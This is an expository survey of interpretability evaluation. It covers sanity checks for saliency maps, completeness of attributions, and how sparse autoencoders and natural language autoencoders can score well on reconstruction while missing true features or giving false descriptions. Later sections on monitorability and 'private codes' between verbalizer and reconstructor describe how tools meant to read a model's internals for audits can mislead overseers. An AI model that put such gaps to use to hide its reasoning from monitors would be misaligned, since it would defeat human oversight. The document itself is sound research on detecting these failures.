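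The randomisation test compares a trained network with a null model, a system known to lack what is being looked for. Unlike a check of the total, it is a test that a method can fail, as guided backpropagation did. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later disputed how much a failure shows, arguing that the choice of images had distorted the comparison. If a picture contains only a single digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights that digit, but a random network may respond to it too, so the maps could be similar through no fault of the method.

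They designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image held a digit and sometimes an added shape, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation's maps differed visibly, and those for the trained networks highlighted the right object.

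Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but suspect this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Even a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and returned the random numbers as attributions would easily meet it, which supports their suspicion.

The findings about other methods have held up better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation again dropped to near zero once the last layer was random. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising from the output layer down as a way to evaluate explanations.

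### What completeness is good for

Completeness rules out some methods. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient at the input is 0, so a method that reports the gradient attributes nothing to x, even though x alone changed the output. A complete method must attribute 1 to x. The gradient is the better answer if the question is how a small change in x would affect the output, and the complete attribution is better if the question is how much x contributed to the difference from the baseline.

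Completeness also gives attributions a unit. If a model sets insurance premiums in dollars, complete attributions are in dollars too, and a reader can interpret each as a share of the difference from the baseline premium. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defends completeness for this reason. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) goes further and holds that completeness is what gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning.

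The size of an attribution can still be misleading. The output of the model f(x₁, x₂) = 0.01 × sin(10,000 × (x₁ − x₂)) always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and it is exactly 0 all along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Yet integrated gradients attributes +100 to x₁ and −100 to x₂, which add up to the correct total of 0. Shapley values avoid this problem because each is an average of differences between actual outputs.

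Completeness can also expose errors in software, as the earlier examples from Captum and SHAP showed. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents axioms as useful for testing implementations. Its method does not satisfy completeness, because it accumulates attributions over many paths through a graph, so developers who use the method cannot test their code this way.

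Attributions have also led to discoveries. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The team then found that the architecture did not combine information about atoms and their bonds as fully as it should. The attributions would have added up to the output with or without this flaw, so the evidence for it came from their pattern, which would probably have looked different in a sound network, and from inspecting the architecture.

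### When simpler models help

The impossibility theorem depends on a rich class of models, so restricting the class can make attributions informative again. In the one-feature example, suppose an auditor knows that the output's slope never changes at a rate greater than M. The slope at input 1 can then differ from the average slope between baseline 0 and that input by at most M/2. For g, M is 4, so an attribution of 1 is compatible with any slope from −1 to 3. If M were below 2, the same attribution would guarantee that the output was rising at the input.

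Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a version of this for many features. They consider methods that are complete and linear and give zero to any feature with no effect. If such a method's attributions also change little when the model's outputs change little, they must be close to the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. The possible gap grows with the model's maximum curvature and is zero for a linear model.

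The paper argues that this is a reason to abandon completeness, because the usual axioms are so restrictive that they force methods into near agreement. Its alternative keeps only linearity. It defines attributions for simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then extends them to other models by writing those models as sums of the simple ones. In the simplest version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output with that feature fixed and the others varying. With a single feature, this is the model's output, which is 1 for both f and g, so dropping completeness does not by itself make an attribution informative about slopes.

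Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a broader result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that agree with the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the remaining models could predict on other inputs. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees of limited depth. The gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative if their slopes and curvature are low.

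So the gradient, like a complete attribution, is informative only with an added assumption about the function. Knowing that g has slope −1 at the input does not determine its value at 1.1, because an arbitrary function could turn sharply in between. If the curvature is at most 4, the value must lie between 0.88 and 0.92. Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem is less with particular methods than with using a few numbers to describe an arbitrarily complex function. Their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more explanations does not solve the problem.

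Even a simple model can have attributions that depend on chance if its features overlap. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study how features rank by importance when two of them carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse the ranking, even though each retrained model's SHAP values still add up to its output. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they studied. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the rankings much more stable, but it reports ties between interchangeable features.

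Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, built around choices such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of a missing feature. Reporting these choices lets a reader work out what the attributions measure. To use the results for restricted models, a reader also needs to know how complex the model is. An auditor can read a decision tree's depth from the model, but a claimed limit on the curvature of a large network needs separate evidence.

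## Reconstruction in dictionary learning

Dictionary learning is an attempt to describe what a network represents between its inputs and output, which attributions don't show, by breaking each activation into a few meaningful parts. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. They train SAEs to reconstruct activations accurately, and many have also treated this accuracy as evidence that the dictionary contains the network's real concepts.

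### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than its activations have numbers. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for thousands that are nearly at right angles. The slight overlaps do little harm if only a few features are active at once. In symbols:

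x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

Here x is the activation, f_j is the direction of feature j, and a_j is how strongly that feature is active. There are many more features than numbers in x, and nearly every a_j is zero.

An SAE tries to recover this sum from the activations alone. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns x into z, which has one number for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its number in z, to produce the reconstruction x̂. Researchers hope that the SAE's entries match the network's features.

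In the original design, training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, accurate reconstruction would be easy. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a baseline that uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The baseline reconstructs every activation perfectly, but for each one it uses about as many components as the activation has numbers.

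Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number kept per activation across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only its own entries.

Researchers usually report the quality of a reconstruction as explained variance:

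explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

An SAE that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

### From a good reconstruction to the right features

The case for treating explained variance as evidence rests on two premises:

1. Activations are sparse sums of the network's true features.
2. A sparse dictionary that rebuilds the activations well must contain those features.

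If both premises are true, good reconstruction shows that the SAE has found the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) explains the intuition behind premise 2, which is that when only a few entries are active, any entry pointing in the wrong direction should badly damage the reconstruction.

A small example shows that premise 2 is false even when premise 1 is true. Suppose a network has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, with perpendicular directions m and p of length 1. Text about a pig produces the activation m + p, since pigs are mammals, and text about any other mammal produces m. One dictionary contains the network's own features, m and p, and a second contains m and the blend (m + p)/√2. Both rebuild every activation exactly. For a pig, the first dictionary uses two entries with values of 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. The second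 uses one entry with a value of √2, which adds about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, which has no entry for the pig feature.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a related fault in real SAEs, which they call feature absorption. An entry for words beginning with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific entries are active instead. They also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active entry, because it would contain a copy of each activation.

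Even a random dictionary can reconstruct activations well if it is large enough. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they are the same. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 to a given activation, and on its own accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. An encoder that can use 20 entries can choose from about 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations, so it can get much closer. The same kind of freedom lets a flat boundary in 100 dimensions separate 100 points however they are grouped.

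Mathematicians who study dictionary learning have long known, as Korznikov and colleagues note, that the data may not determine the dictionary unless strong conditions hold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls identifiability a "bare minimum" for certain applications and gives conditions under which the data nearly determine both the dictionary and the values of its entries. But the paper does not claim that an SAE meeting these conditions has recovered the process that produced the data, because checking the underlying mathematical property exactly is computationally intractable.

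In practice, retraining often changes the dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. The runs might have found different parts of one larger set of features, but we cannot tell from their reconstruction scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

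### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and built each activation from about 20 of them. Premise 1 was therefore true by design. They also gave each SAE the correct settings, 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, which developers don't know for a real network.

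When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues say people would normally consider this reasonably strong. Yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any entry in the BatchTopK dictionary, and the other two designs also recovered almost none. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. They suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

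Real features probably differ greatly in how often they occur, so the team also ran a version in which a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs then had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Explained variance therefore gave no evidence of which design had recovered more features.

The SAEs mostly missed the rare features, and the loss barely penalizes this. If 20 equally strong features are active on average, a feature that appears in 1 of every 100,000 activations accounts for about one two-millionth of the variance. An SAE could miss it completely with no visible change in its score. This matters for safety audits because auditors may be looking for something that a model rarely does.

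These features occurred independently of one another, unlike mammals and pigs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general feature is present. No SAE design recovered the features perfectly, although they were again true directions by construction. Each entry was scored on how well it identified when its matching feature was active, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The best design averaged about 0.88 over all entries. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the data contained enough information to identify the features more accurately.

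Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction was also misleading. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose entries one at a time to fit what the earlier entries left over, had the best explained variance but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor explained variance. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs rebuilt the activations better but matched the features less well, because their more flexible encoder had learned to exploit the overlaps.

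Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and again found that TopK recovered features best, but Matryoshka came last. The two papers measure recovery differently, and Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their earlier experiment, so the disagreement may reflect how the Matryoshka SAEs were trained rather than how well they can perform.

In these results, higher explained variance often went with better recovery. But TopK with 20 active entries and BatchTopK with 100 had almost the same explained variance (0.897 and 0.891), while their average similarity to the true features differed (0.64 and 0.49). Explained variance can give some indication of recovery, but how much depends on which designs are compared.

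### SAEs with random parts

On a real language model, one can still ask how well an SAE would score if it could not learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, where each activation has 2,304 numbers. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries. Alongside each ordinary SAE, they trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its initial random directions throughout training, and only the encoder and the biases can learn.
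- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which fix the pattern that each entry responds to, while its thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The team compared explained variance and three other scores. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe what makes an entry active. Sparse probing picks the entry that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that entry classifies new texts. Causal editing replaces some of the entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about which language Parisians speak as French.

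The best score from any restricted version was 0.79 on explained variance (0.85 for the ordinary SAE), 0.87 on interpretability (0.90), 0.69 on probing (0.72) and 0.73 on editing (0.72). No single restricted version achieved all four of these scores. The table lists each version's scores separately for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
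|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's strong probing score shows how well a large dictionary can score by chance. Among tens of thousands of entries, one is likely to correlate with almost any property. The editing test allows similar selection, because it trains a mask that selects which entries to swap.

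Ordinary SAEs reconstruct better than the restricted versions, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the two as matching. Across two designs and three layers from two language models, the ordinary SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Explained variance therefore distinguishes ordinary SAEs from restricted ones, but only if someone has trained the restricted ones and measured their scores. An auditor who saw only a score of 0.79 would have no reason to suspect that the dictionary was still close to random.

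The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the decoder almost certainly can't represent that feature exactly. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would involve a lot of learning. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and editing to 0.68.

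The soft-frozen results therefore show that an SAE can score well with directions that are far from exact matches, not that it can score well without learning anything about the network. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter comparison, and its editing score was much lower. Its encoder is still trained, however, so none of the three is a completely untrained SAE.

TopK's success on artificial data shows that an SAE can recover features under the right conditions. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language models, because restricted TopK SAEs also scored close to ordinary ones on Gemma. But this similarity is not proof that TopK missed the model's features if such scores cannot show that an SAE has found them. It is still unknown whether TopK recovers more of a real model's features than the other designs do.

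### Scoring descriptions of entries

Automated interpretability saves a person from having to inspect thousands of entries. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model first reads passages in which an entry was active, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description, such as "words about deadlines". A model acting as judge then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages, four that activated the entry and ten random ones. The judge predicts which passages activate the entry, and the score is its accuracy.

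These scores need a baseline too. If none of the random passages activates the entry, a judge that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 activating passages and 50 others, so the same judge would score 50%, and a score of 0.8 is much further above the baseline in their version.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* mainly uses a variant called fuzzing. The judge sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether those words are the ones that activate the entry. The study reports the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. In another variant, the judge picks out activating passages, and in a third, it predicts how strongly the entry activates at each word.

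In this experiment, the researchers trained ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights, whereas Korznikov and colleagues had put random parts into SAEs for a trained network. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random networks were untrained Pythia models, and others were trained models whose weights the researchers had replaced with random numbers of similar size. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

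A random network can produce describable entries because its input is text, which already has structure. Multiplying a sparse sum by any matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + a_m(Wf_m)

The multiplication changes the directions but not the strengths, so the result is as sparse as before. A real layer also contains steps other than multiplication, but in small simulations, random networks with such steps preserved or even increased the sparsity. An SAE trained on a random network can therefore have an entry that is active on the word "river" and is accurately described as "the word river".

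A control condition supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the numbers that represent each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the network had no consistent input to preserve. The fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. A high score is good evidence that an entry responds to a consistent pattern in the text, but little evidence that the network learned that pattern.

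The study also found that one measure, how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words, did separate trained from random networks. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, entries tended to stay tied to one or a few words. The noise control also had a wide spread, so this measure is not enough on its own. The paper does not conclude from the similar interpretability scores that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

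### Measures that separate trained from untrained

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, using images that people had already labelled. The monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate an entry resemble one another, was nearly the same for all three. Another score, based on predicting labelled concepts from entries, distinguished them on everyday scenes but not on bird photographs. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of how well an SAE preserves which images are close to each other.

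Klotz and colleagues' own two measures did separate the three conditions. The first finds up to three entries that together best match a human label, such as "striped belly". The second uses pairs of images that differ in only one respect, such as a bird before and after an image editor changes its plain belly to a striped one. After the edit, entries matched to "striped" should become active and those matched to "plain" should become inactive. The score on this second measure fell almost to zero for the untrained SAE.

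The edited images also showed that some matches were only correlations. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. Untrained SAEs also match labels better as they grow, because there are more entries to choose from, so the researchers subtract the untrained score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

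SAEBench provides some of the best evidence that SAEs pick up things a language model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on the same network before training. SAEs from the trained network did much better at sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better at automated interpretability. SAEs from the untrained network scored higher on another test, which is based on classifiers, although according to the paper, scores on this test are not comparable between networks.

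Part of the probing gap comes from the network rather than the SAE. A classifier using the full activations, with no SAE, was 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% accurate on the random one. Still, the SAEs from the random network did about as badly as individual numbers from its activations, or worse, which suggests they found few meaningful entries.

The result for spurious correlation removal is harder to interpret. The test starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to use gender as a clue to profession. The tester then deletes the entries most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier identifies professions. Chanin applied this test to artificial data and included a perfect SAE, built from the true features, which scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With many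 entries deleted, SAEs closer to the true features tended to score worse.

Sparse probing did better in the same audit. Its scores generally rose with the similarity between entries and true features, and a version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure tested. But it could not distinguish good SAEs from excellent ones. On the simplest tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

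### What reconstruction is good for

Poor reconstruction is informative, because anything missing from x̂ is missing from every explanation based on the dictionary. An auditor who searches the entries of an SAE with an explained variance of 0.85 and finds no sign of deception has not examined the remaining 15% of the variance. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

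Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, although some matter more to the network than others. A measure called loss recovered takes this into account by inserting the reconstruction into the network in place of the activation and letting the network continue:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the network's normal error at predicting the next word, H* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace it. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss, even though an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 would make the network a much worse language model. The percentage is high mainly because replacing the activation with zeros increases the error so much.

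Reconstruction error is also precise. In Chanin's audit, it separated different SAEs more clearly and fluctuated less during training than any other measure, so it is useful for noticing when training has stalled or a change has broken something. But precision alone doesn't make it a measure of feature recovery.

Developers have trained SAEs on large models including Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2. Researchers use them to label individual entries, then strengthen or suppress an entry to see how the model's behaviour changes. A label can fail this test if the behaviour doesn't change as the label predicts. SAEs need no labelled examples, so they can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for.

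When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods often do better than SAEs. Chanin cites studies in which ordinary classifiers outperformed SAEs at detecting concepts and prompting outperformed SAEs at steering a model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems on a safety-related task and made SAE research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind released a second collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later that year. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with text, but they are also trained to reconstruct activations.

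## Text explanations scored by reconstruction

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes an activation in a few short passages, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Readers no longer have to work out what each entry in an SAE's dictionary means. But the score is still explained variance, and a false description can score well.

### How an NLA works

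Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with the model they want to study, the target model, and choose one of its layers, often about two-thirds of the way through. They then make two modified copies of the model:

- The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation goes into the prompt as if it were a word, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
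- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the description, and a simple learned step turns its own last activation into a guess at the original.

Neither copy can do its job at first. The verbalizer has not been trained on inputs where an activation takes the place of a word, so it writes nonsense. To give both copies a warm start, the team cuts passages of text at random points and asks Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name of the dynasty needed completing. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation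 contains, and the team acknowledges that they introduce unknown biases.

The main stage trains both copies together, without any summaries, to reduce a single quantity:

error = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, AV(h) is the verbalizer's description and AR(AV(h)) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to favor descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. By the end of training, explained variance reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

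Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable or to relate in meaning to the activation. The warm start and the penalty keep it readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while explained variance kept rising.

### The same score from false descriptions

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Take a working NLA and exchange the words "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever the verbalizer writes them. Then exchange them back just before the reconstructor reads the text. If σ stands for the exchange, the new round trip is

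(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

which is the old one. Every activation comes back exactly as before, so explained variance is identical, but a person reading the description would learn the opposite of what the original said. Between these two NLAs, the score has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

Training is unlikely to produce that particular exchange, because the warm start begins in normal English and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to it. The proof also does not show whether higher scores tend to go with truer descriptions among the NLAs that training does produce.

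In an experiment Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only the warm start. For one NLA, Claude wrote the usual summaries. For the other, they asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. Both NLAs then went through the same joint training. Another Claude model checked each claim in their descriptions of 1,000 new texts and counted it as plausible if it was true of the text.

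| Warm start | Explained variance after warm start | Explained variance after joint training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Joint training almost closed the gap in explained variance but left a tenfold gap in plausibility. It also made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate, even though the NLA's score rose.

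Zhang and Turner's main explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. One passage, an advertisement for a textile workshop, broke off at "wheat". Claude invented a numbered list of seven traditional grains but still reported that the final word was "wheat". The last paragraph of an NLA description usually covers the final token (the last word or piece of a word). Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, it reached 0.67. They also suggest that Claude's false statements may vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to decode.

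Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for a similar model, Qwen3-8B, on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an explained variance of 0.64. An NLA's score of 0.70 looks much less impressive compared with this baseline than with 0, because anyone with the transcript can copy its last few words.

The false-start experiment is limited because even the ordinary NLA's claims were mostly false, so it compares a poor NLA with a worse one. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible. Yet its explained variance was only 0.61. Someone choosing by explained variance alone would have preferred the false-start NLA, although scores for different target models are not strictly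 comparable.

Joint training does remove some kinds of useless text. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of 780 training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and training does not penalize it for being false.

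### Changing one claim at a time

An explained variance of 0.7 describes an NLA as a whole, but an auditor usually wants to know whether to believe a particular sentence. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model changed one specific claim in a description to a false alternative and left the rest alone. Dingeto then measured how far the reconstruction score fell:

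score = (cos − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the true activation, and floor is its average for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 therefore means the reconstruction is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The original descriptions averaged 0.84.

Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. For the great majority of claims, the reconstruction would have been about as good if the verbalizer had written something else.

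Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the method misses some real dependence. In a control test with a topic known to be in the activation, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. The result also depends on careful editing. One language model Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the apparent dependence about seven times as high. The model used for the audit made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

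The score seems to come from the description's general subject. Paraphrasing the description lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The details matter little partly because the activation mostly lacks them. After correction for chance, a simple classifier could recover specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the general topic. The verbalizer still adds details, and a wrong one barely lowers the score.

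Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. The team therefore advises users to read descriptions for recurring themes and to check anything important by other means.

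### Private codes

In Dingeto's audit, most false details did not harm the reconstruction because the reconstructor ignored them. A reconstructor could also rely on false words, if it and the verbalizer have come to use them in a way that no outsider would understand. To look for this, Dingeto trained small models on stories made from a template. Each story mentions a character, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the object and the activity, so it cannot contain the activity or the ending. The template supplies the correct answer for every slot.

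In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description, which scored 0.94, placed her at a market with a mirror and had her go on to paint. Changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered the score by only 0.01, but changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14, so the reconstruction depended more on the false words than on the true one.

Dingeto calls such words private codes and found them in all five runs that used standard training. To expose them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In slots that carried codes, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reconstruction.

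To look for hidden codes in full-sized NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. These changes reduced explained variance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This check could have failed, because explained variance would have dropped sharply if the verbalizer had encoded information in odd word choices or in the order of its points.

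Rewording might still miss a code like the one in Dingeto's story. If "market" stands for "forest", a reconstructor that knows French could also read "marché" as "forest". Swapping the reconstructor is a better test for this. Denamganaï tried a version of it on two released NLAs and found private conventions in the one for Google's Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

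Suppose an NLA has no private codes and gets every detail of the text right. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that its reconstruction score would still not support what people most want to learn from it. They imagine a two-part description in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.

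The part about "sorry" and "unfortunately" identifies the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The part about softening bad news says what the activation does. If someone replaced that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new wording moved the reconstruction closer to the activation or further from it. A false account can therefore score as well as the true one. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for officers to pick them out without establishing what the suspect did.

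A claim about what an activation does needs a different test, such as changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a study in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal feature they had labelled "Texas" and put in one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The swap would probably not have had that effect if the label had been wrong.

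Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying and describing on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short true account of each conversation, along with versions that each had one or two claims altered. Another language model, given only the NLA's description, had to rank the true account above the altered versions. It scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, where 0% is the result with mismatched descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking. Given the conversation itself instead of the description, it scored 92% to 100%.

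The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from. When the wrong accounts described other conversations, scores for Qwen were between 58% and 74%. So the descriptions carried information about the activation, but not enough to separate a true account from a close but false one.

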